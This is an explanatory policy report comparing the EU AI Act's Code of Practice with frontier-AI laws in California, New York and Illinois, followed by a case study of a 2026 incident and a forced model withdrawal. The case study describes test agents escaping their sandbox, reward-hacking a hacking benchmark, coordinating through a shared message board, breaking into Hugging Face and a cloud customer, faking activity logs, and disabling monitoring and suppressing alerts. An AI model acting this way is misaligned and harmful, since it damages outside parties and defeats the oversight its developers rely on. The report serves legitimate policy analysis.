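The Code requires safeguards that suit the way a company distributes its model, so a developer that followed it would find it very hard to justify publishing a model's parameters. The developer couldn't screen conversations on other people's computers, and users could remove the trained refusals with a small amount of further training. The effects of filtering the training data would survive the release, but a determined user could add some of the missing material. An honest assessment would probably lead the developer to keep the parameters private.

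But a developer with no staff, customers or money in Europe could ignore the Code and the Act. The Commission could order it to withdraw the model and could press European hosting companies to delete their copies. Neither step would affect people who had already downloaded the model or anyone outside Europe. A virus released on another continent could still reach the EU.

Publishing a model's parameters also weakens the protection of other models. Under the Code, the duty to secure a model ends when its parameters become public, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download. This exemption is logical, because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model, but it means one powerful open-weight release can lower the security required at many companies.

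The EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's Joint Research Centre have begun testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Tests like these could help hospitals and governments prepare for what attackers might do with the models, but they can't undo a release.

### The Act and the five questions

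The Act covers today's frontier models fairly well. Its threshold of 10^25 operations includes most of them, and the Commission can designate others. One temporary gap is that developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Act also applies before harm occurs, which is its main advantage over a lawsuit. It probably applies early enough to help prevent an attack with a biological weapon, because most attackers would need to obtain the model first. But it may apply too late to prevent loss of control, because the Commission's authority over testing and internal deployment is uncertain.

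Whether the duties reduce risk depends on the developer. A conscientious company would put real effort into following the Code and might hold back a dangerous model, but a careless one could set lenient risk tiers and write a persuasive report. In an open letter described by Uuk, civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about training compute and test results independently. Such checks would probably improve safety more than another reporting duty.

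The Act's enforcement powers are strong but untested. A fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover would hurt a global company, and losing the European market would hurt it more. But the Commission has yet to show that it can find a violation quickly and defend its decision in court.

Foreign companies such as OpenAI and Google have a reason to comply with the Act because they want European customers. The Act is much harder to enforce against a foreign open-weight developer that doesn't want them. Even a successful withdrawal order would apply only to the EU market, and the developer could continue to train and use the model at home.

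### The burden on European firms

Many European executives think the AI Act will leave the continent further behind. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the EU to suspend the Act's main duties for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's ability to compete. Their concern has some basis. A large American company can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over far more revenue than a European start-up can, and a firm unsure of its duties may delay a product or launch it elsewhere.

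This objection is stronger against the high-risk rules than against the rules on catastrophic risk. Many European employers, banks and manufacturers use or sell high-risk systems, and the Omnibus has already given them more time. The safety chapter of the Code concerns only what the European Commission calls "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". Most of these providers are American or Chinese. The Code also lets smaller companies send shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help with testing.

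The open letter's signatories go further and argue that full enforcement would benefit European companies. This is plausible for firms that build products on other companies' models, since they would know more about what they were buying and face less risk from a supplier's failure. Full enforcement would also prevent foreign developers from gaining an advantage by ignoring rules that European ones follow. The argument is harder to make for Mistral, which competes directly with much richer American companies and must pay for similar safety work. That may justify public help with the cost of testing, but not weaker rules, because a European company's model can be as dangerous as any other.

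## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's rules for frontier models, so three states have written their own. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, New York passed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). They hope their laws will together set a national standard, since a company is unlikely to build a separate model for the other 47 states.

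### What the laws require

New York and Illinois closely followed California's definitions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that has trained or started to train one is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

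SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
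- evade the control of its developer or user

This covers the worst forms of malicious use and loss of control, but leaves out harms that build up gradually, such as job losses. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so SB 53, like the EU's AI Act, does little about governments that use AI to concentrate power.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new frontier model it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, though it can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

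SB 53 regulates internal deployment more strongly than the EU's Code of Practice in one respect. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its frontier models. The state could therefore learn about a dangerous model that the company never releases. But the company can choose another "reasonable schedule", and the Office gets only a summary.

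SB 53 also protects some employees, who may know what a developer's summary leaves out. It forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing safety staff who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report legal violations.

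New York added a provision giving its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad power to write and enforce rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's law could therefore become stricter without another vote. Illinois added a requirement that large developers pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance and, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats, publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

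| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

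The fines in California's SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has very little revenue must still report incidents and publish basic facts about its frontier models, though the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

### Why lawmakers chose disclosure

California's legislature had passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They would also have needed a yearly third-party audit (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

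OpenAI, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill. Critics argued that it would make developers liable for what other people did with their models and would discourage open-weight releases. Supporters replied that a company taking reasonable care would face little legal risk.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules informed by better evidence about where the technology was heading. A California Assembly committee quotes him as calling for an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

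Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53 followed the report's emphasis on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. There is a good case for collecting facts first if nobody knows what level of safety to require. A disclosure law was also easier to pass, because the leading companies already published safety frameworks and could not easily argue that a duty to do so was unworkable. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

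Much the same happened in New York. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise dropped the prohibition. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS finds that across the states, the strictest bills failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

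### The company sets the standard

SB 53 requires a company to keep its promises about safety but doesn't specify what those promises must be. A company could decide that a 5% chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack was acceptable, publish that standard, follow it and comply with the law. The EU's Code of Practice also lets companies choose their standards, but the European Commission can order a company to reduce a risk, a power that SB 53 doesn't give California.

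A dispute in February 2026 exposed this weakness. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards.

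Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading. The company argued that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it had published with the model.

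The legal question was therefore what OpenAI had meant by its own sentence, not whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI may have described its intention honestly, but a law that depends on the company's wording rewards vague frameworks, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a precise promise. OpenAI could also have changed the framework before the release and published its reasons afterwards. The maximum fine for a single violation was $1 million, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 can fine.

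The dispute also shows why disclosure is useful. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with its promises only because OpenAI had published both documents. But California has no inspectors inside the companies. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's auditors should find more, but they too will mostly check whether a company follows its own framework.

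In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had escaped their developers' controls, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing during training as well as at release, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. The legislature would have to pass most of these into law.

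### What falls below 10^26 operations

A model can be among the most capable in the world without being a "frontier model" under California's SB 53, which counts both pre-training and post-training toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish clarified that this figure covered both pre-training and post-training, as the forum user backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

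A company with even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but most of the duties apply only to its models above the threshold.

| Duty in SB 53 | Who has it | Which models it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Publish a report at release | Frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | Frontier models |
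| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Report serious incidents | Frontier developers | Frontier models; reports on others are optional |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Protect whistleblowers | Frontier developers | Any general-purpose model |

Suppose a large company trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and later uses better methods to train an equally capable one with 8 × 10^25. It must publish risk assessments for the first model but can release the second without any. If the second model escaped and injured someone, the company wouldn't have to file an incident report under SB 53. The law would still protect a member of its safety staff who warned the attorney general about the danger, but only if the company had trained, or started training, a model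 above 10^26 operations.

The Midas Project's complaint faced the same difficulty. OpenAI doesn't publish how much compute it uses to train its models, so the attorney general would first have needed to establish that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed the threshold.

A developer could also stay under the compute limit through distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher model's answers. SB 53 adds together a model's original training and any later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting the work into stages. But the law doesn't mention the compute used to train a teacher model, so probably only the student's own training would count.

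Lawmakers had some warning of this. In March 2025, almost seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic told the programmer Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, was trained with less than 10^26 operations. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for relying on size and cost, yet he signed SB 53 with the same compute threshold.

The gap will widen if training keeps getting more efficient. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. An ability that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. It would fall below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months.

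California can correct the threshold, but legislators would have to act. The California Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions. A lower threshold would help for a while. Applying the duties to every highly capable model from a large developer, whatever its training compute, would be more durable, but the state would need a workable way to measure capability. The revenue test could continue to spare small firms the heaviest duties.

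### The federal attempt to override the states

Congress can override state law, and some Republicans have tried since 2025 to use that power against state AI laws. That year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's spending package. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

In an executive order on December 11, 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order itself left SB 53 in force. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. The law firm Skadden warned in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the Justice Department might challenge the act.

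Congress has not overridden any of the three state laws. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress to override state laws that placed undue burdens on AI and to stop states from regulating AI development, while leaving them room to protect children and prosecute fraud. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would create federal rules and block state laws on model development for three years. Its sponsors have not formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

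Supporters of preemption argue that AI companies serve a national market and shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. State laws also raise a democratic objection, since California's voters can in effect set rules for people in Texas, who never elected California's legislature. The federal government also knows far more than any state about foreign threats and classified weapons research.

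Opponents of preemption reply that Congress has repeatedly failed to pass its own rules, so overriding state laws could leave frontier models with almost no binding safety law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that Newsom defended SB 53 partly by pointing to the lack of "a comprehensive federal framework". States can also experiment, as Illinois has done with audits, and Congress can copy whatever works.

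The argument that state laws create a patchwork of rules is reasonable for the hundreds of state bills on other AI subjects, but weak for these three laws. They apply mainly to a few very rich companies, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that they share a core template. California also lets its Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent federal incident report instead of a state one. Still, state legislators accept the case for uniformity within their own states, since both SB 53 and SB 315 override local AI rules. A federal law at least as strict would be better than all three, mainly because it would cover the whole country, but replacing them with a weaker one would make the public less safe.

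### How the laws fare on the five questions

The laws are better at covering the right companies than the right models. They apply before harm occurs, and California's summaries of internal risks give the state a chance to notice loss of control early. But early notice is of limited use because the office that receives the summaries can't order a company to stop.

California could require little of the developer in the EU example, where a model helps a novice grow a dangerous virus. If training the model took more than 10^26 operations, a large developer would have to assess it under its own framework and publish a summary at release. Bad publicity might persuade the company to add safeguards. But if its framework allowed the release, SB 53 would give the state no power to demand a filter or order the model withdrawn. The state could fine the company for breaking its framework or misleading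 the public, but a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could treat a $1 million fine as a minor expense.

State laws are even harder to enforce against foreign developers. SB 53 doesn't limit its definition of a developer to American companies, so California could try to sue a Chinese firm that sells a frontier model there. But it would have little chance of collecting a fine from a firm with no American assets, and it couldn't recall an open-weight model. The law wouldn't cover many such models anyway. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a thirtieth of California's threshold.

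## OpenAI's escaped test agents, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked another company. This was the first publicly confirmed case of AI systems choosing an outside target and attacking it against their developer's wishes. California officials concluded that the state's new incident-reporting law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

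### From the first note to the alert

The trouble began during training in May. OpenAI kept its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with little or no internet access, and most agents were supposed to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on May 12 an agent that couldn't find a file left a note asking other agents for it. Others found the note and left their own, creating an unofficial message board. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders responsible for security incidents did not understand its significance.

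On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test, according to OpenAI's August technical report. A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The company took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

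The next day agents were on the internet again. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. On July 9 an agent broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal, and agents later used it to launch further attacks. Modal's technology chief said that the customer had left the application open to anyone and that Modal's own platform was not compromised (Nolan, 2026, *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*).

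Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, reported it to the FBI and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

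By then the agents were also attacking OpenAI's own research network, which set off an alert on July 19. The next day OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on July 21.

### Cheating on a test

ExploitGym asks a model to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents looked for the answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means finding an unintended way to earn a high score.

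The attack was useless even for cheating. Most agents had already found the hidden text by other means. They had read online that the grader would also check how they got it, but OpenAI's version did not. Some agents declined to take part, and one wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "clearly unethical". Another had similar doubts but continued after a fellow agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

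OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, after improving the monitors, but the estimate suggests that fairly ordinary precautions could have prevented the attack.

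### The training pause and the August reports

On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. In August it said it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). When OpenAI published its full account on August 26, some work was resuming, but its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. The pause set OpenAI back, but it affected only one company, and smaller-scale training continued.

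METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published a separate review the same day. According to Mission Local, it found that about 1,200 agents had found the message board, 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, and agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But the reviewers looked only at June 26 to July 13. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it had investigated and responded. Their review is good evidence of what the agents did, but it doesn't show whether managers ignored warnings.

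### Why state law required no report

Only California's SB 53 was in force in July, but all three state laws use the same four-clause definition of a "critical safety incident," according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

| What a developer must report | Did the July attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury | No, nobody was hurt |
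| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage | No, the damage was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | No, OpenAI lost control but nobody was hurt |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

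The fourth clause applies only if an incident meets three conditions. The first is deception. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the agents might have used every available means to solve their tasks, without trying to hide anything. The faked logs revealed in August make deception easier to show.

The second condition, that the behavior occurred outside a test designed to elicit it, was probably met. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not deception of OpenAI or attacks on real companies. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law excludes only behavior that the evaluation was designed to elicit.

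The third condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. The attack did little damage and came nowhere near killing 50 people. But OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models make loss of control possible. A state lawyer could use that admission to argue that the attack revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

On August 10 Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey 2026) concluded that the attack would not have triggered a report under any of the three laws, and *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) said this was likely. These conclusions were reasonable given the facts known in July, but the August reports make them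 less certain.

Even so, the clause is badly designed. To know whether to report, a company has to decide whether its model deceived it and made a catastrophe more likely, and that may take months of investigation. Arnold and Llerena point out that incident reports are supposed to produce this kind of information.

The public would also have learned very little from a report under SB 53. The law requires little more than a date and a short summary and exempts the report from public-records requests, although state officials can share it with legislators and the governor (CalMatters (2025)). OpenAI's first announcement contained more than the law requires. It is also unclear whether the law covered these models, because OpenAI has not said whether either took more than 10^26 operations to train.

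Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack, and he is probably right. The bill counted a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It did not require deception or an injury.

### European, criminal and civil law

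The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, has a lower threshold for reporting than the state laws. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied data from private Hugging Face datasets, so if the model was on the EU market, OpenAI probably had to send the AI Office a first report by about July 25.

It is less clear that the duty applied to the research model that did most of the damage, because the AI Act excludes research and testing before release. The European Commission also couldn't enforce the duty until August 2. In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI how many incidents there had been, which suggests it had not received a complete account.

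Computer-crime law offers little help. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately carried out the same attack, it would likely be a crime and would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions. But prosecutors can't charge software, there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack, and carelessness in running a test is not enough. The case would be much stronger if employees had known that agents were attacking another company and let them continue. The June 27 alert doesn't show that they knew, because it concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network.

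Hugging Face could sue for negligence. OpenAI is a rich and identifiable defendant, and its own report describes warning signs from May and June. However, courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial loss. Any damages would also reflect the modest harm that occurred, such as the cost of investigation and repairs, rather than the much greater harm a similar escape might cause. Customers whose data the agents reached would have to prove their own losses.

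Hugging Face also had reasons to cooperate. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for the details of the hack and for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI admitted the company to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its cybersecurity models.

### The gap over internal deployment

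The research model was more capable than anything OpenAI sold and ran with fewer safeguards. It was never meant for customers, so rules that start at release would never have applied to it. Rules that cover unreleased models mostly apply only when there is death, injury or enormous damage, so a model can break into another company without triggering them.

Customers were in some ways better protected than OpenAI's own network. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A regulator that examined only the public product could therefore have found it reasonably safe while a much more dangerous version was running inside the company.

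SB 53 requires companies to summarize risks from internal use of their models. But Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law requires a company to report only on the assessments it chooses to make, the company has a reason to make fewer or weaker ones. Covino and colleagues say the federal government does not require companies to report on internal models or incidents.

There are good reasons to treat testing differently from release. Developers have to study dangerous abilities to guard against them, and a duty to report every failed escape could overwhelm officials with reports of harmless events. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services said SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But Hugging Face was not part of OpenAI's test and had not agreed to the risk. A duty to report only when a model enters an outsider's systems without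 permission would have covered this attack and exempted most testing.

### Whether voluntary disclosure worked

There is a decent case that it did. OpenAI announced its role a day after connecting the attack to its agents. It then published a detailed technical report and let in outside reviewers, none of which SB 53 required. Delangue praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A company that feared punishment for every disclosure might have disclosed much less.

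But OpenAI's disclosure was less voluntary than it looks, because the company would have struggled to keep its role secret for long. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

OpenAI did worse at disclosing incidents that no victim had announced, which are a better test of voluntary disclosure. Mission Local reports that in September Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. California's attorney general later alleged that OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

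The late alert is another weakness. It came on July 19, eleven days after the agents returned to the internet on July 8 and more than seven weeks after a team first saw the warning signs. Hugging Face had to defend itself without knowing what it was facing. Many experts Bailey spoke to assumed that a foreign government was responsible. In a more serious attack, a mistake like that could lead a government to retaliate against the wrong country.

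OpenAI reportedly missed other warnings. Nolan, citing Reuters, writes that an agent had left notes during earlier tests for later versions of itself about evading OpenAI's restrictions, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in at least one instance. Covino and colleagues cite media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to such incidents. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a quicker response.

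*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other companies had no incidents or did not disclose them. Voluntary disclosure also attracts scrutiny that silent competitors avoid, so the most open company may suffer most.

### What the official investigations have found

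On August 4 a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, criticising it for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Alabama served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on August 24, and California did the same at the end of September. The US Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly stepping up a probe of OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

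California went furthest when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. In the complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The state still has to prove these allegations.

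OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had been transparent and had cooperated with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. Neither requires as large an injury as SB 53 does. The competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be just $400,000, although it could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. More importantly, Bonta asks for an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. That could make the company safer,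 but it would come long after the attack and bind only one developer.

### What has changed since July

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal would cover conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information. This would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but not the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network. The attack on OpenAI may be the better warning of loss of control, because agents with power over a developer's systems could interfere with the tests and monitors meant to restrain them.

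California had not closed the gap by November. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) listed adequate reporting of serious incidents as something the state still needed to secure. New York may be able to act sooner by using its rule-making power under the RAISE Act.

OpenAI has changed its practices more quickly. It now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning during any training or testing with access to tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After an alert of the highest severity, staff are expected to pause the training or test unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If staff had followed such a rule on June 27, they might have stopped the test two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

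*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September by OpenAI's global affairs chief (Lehane, 2026), says the company was still developing a framework for reporting serious cases in which models act against their developers' intentions, including in internal use. Lehane also supported a law requiring prompt written notice to organisations whose systems a model has entered. Such notice would have helped Hugging Face once OpenAI knew what had happened, but regulators would not learn from it how often a company loses control of its models.

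According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it had deployed internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. The new safeguards depend heavily on that kind of monitoring.

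## The US government's forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models, June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after their release. Congress had never passed a law for this purpose. The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which restrict the goods and technology that may go to foreigners.

### Claude Mythos and the testing agreements

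According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, Anthropic revealed in April that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was extraordinarily good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. The company gave it only to a small group of partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, to use for defence.

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it was already fighting the government in two federal courts over a separate dispute. The company had refused to let the US military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the Department of Defense had labelled it a supply chain risk, which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology.

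Other officials were working with AI companies to test their models. On May 5, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. But companies took part voluntarily, and the agreements didn't let CAISI block releases.

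### The June executive order

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on May 21, but the White House postponed the signing over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness. The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The FDA is the US agency that must approve new medicines before they can be sold.

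The order that Trump signed on June 2 is much milder. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told agencies to design a "voluntary framework" within 60 days. It has three main parts:

- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.
- A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
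- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the partners' early access, so the public might wait much longer. The order also states that nothing in that section of it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

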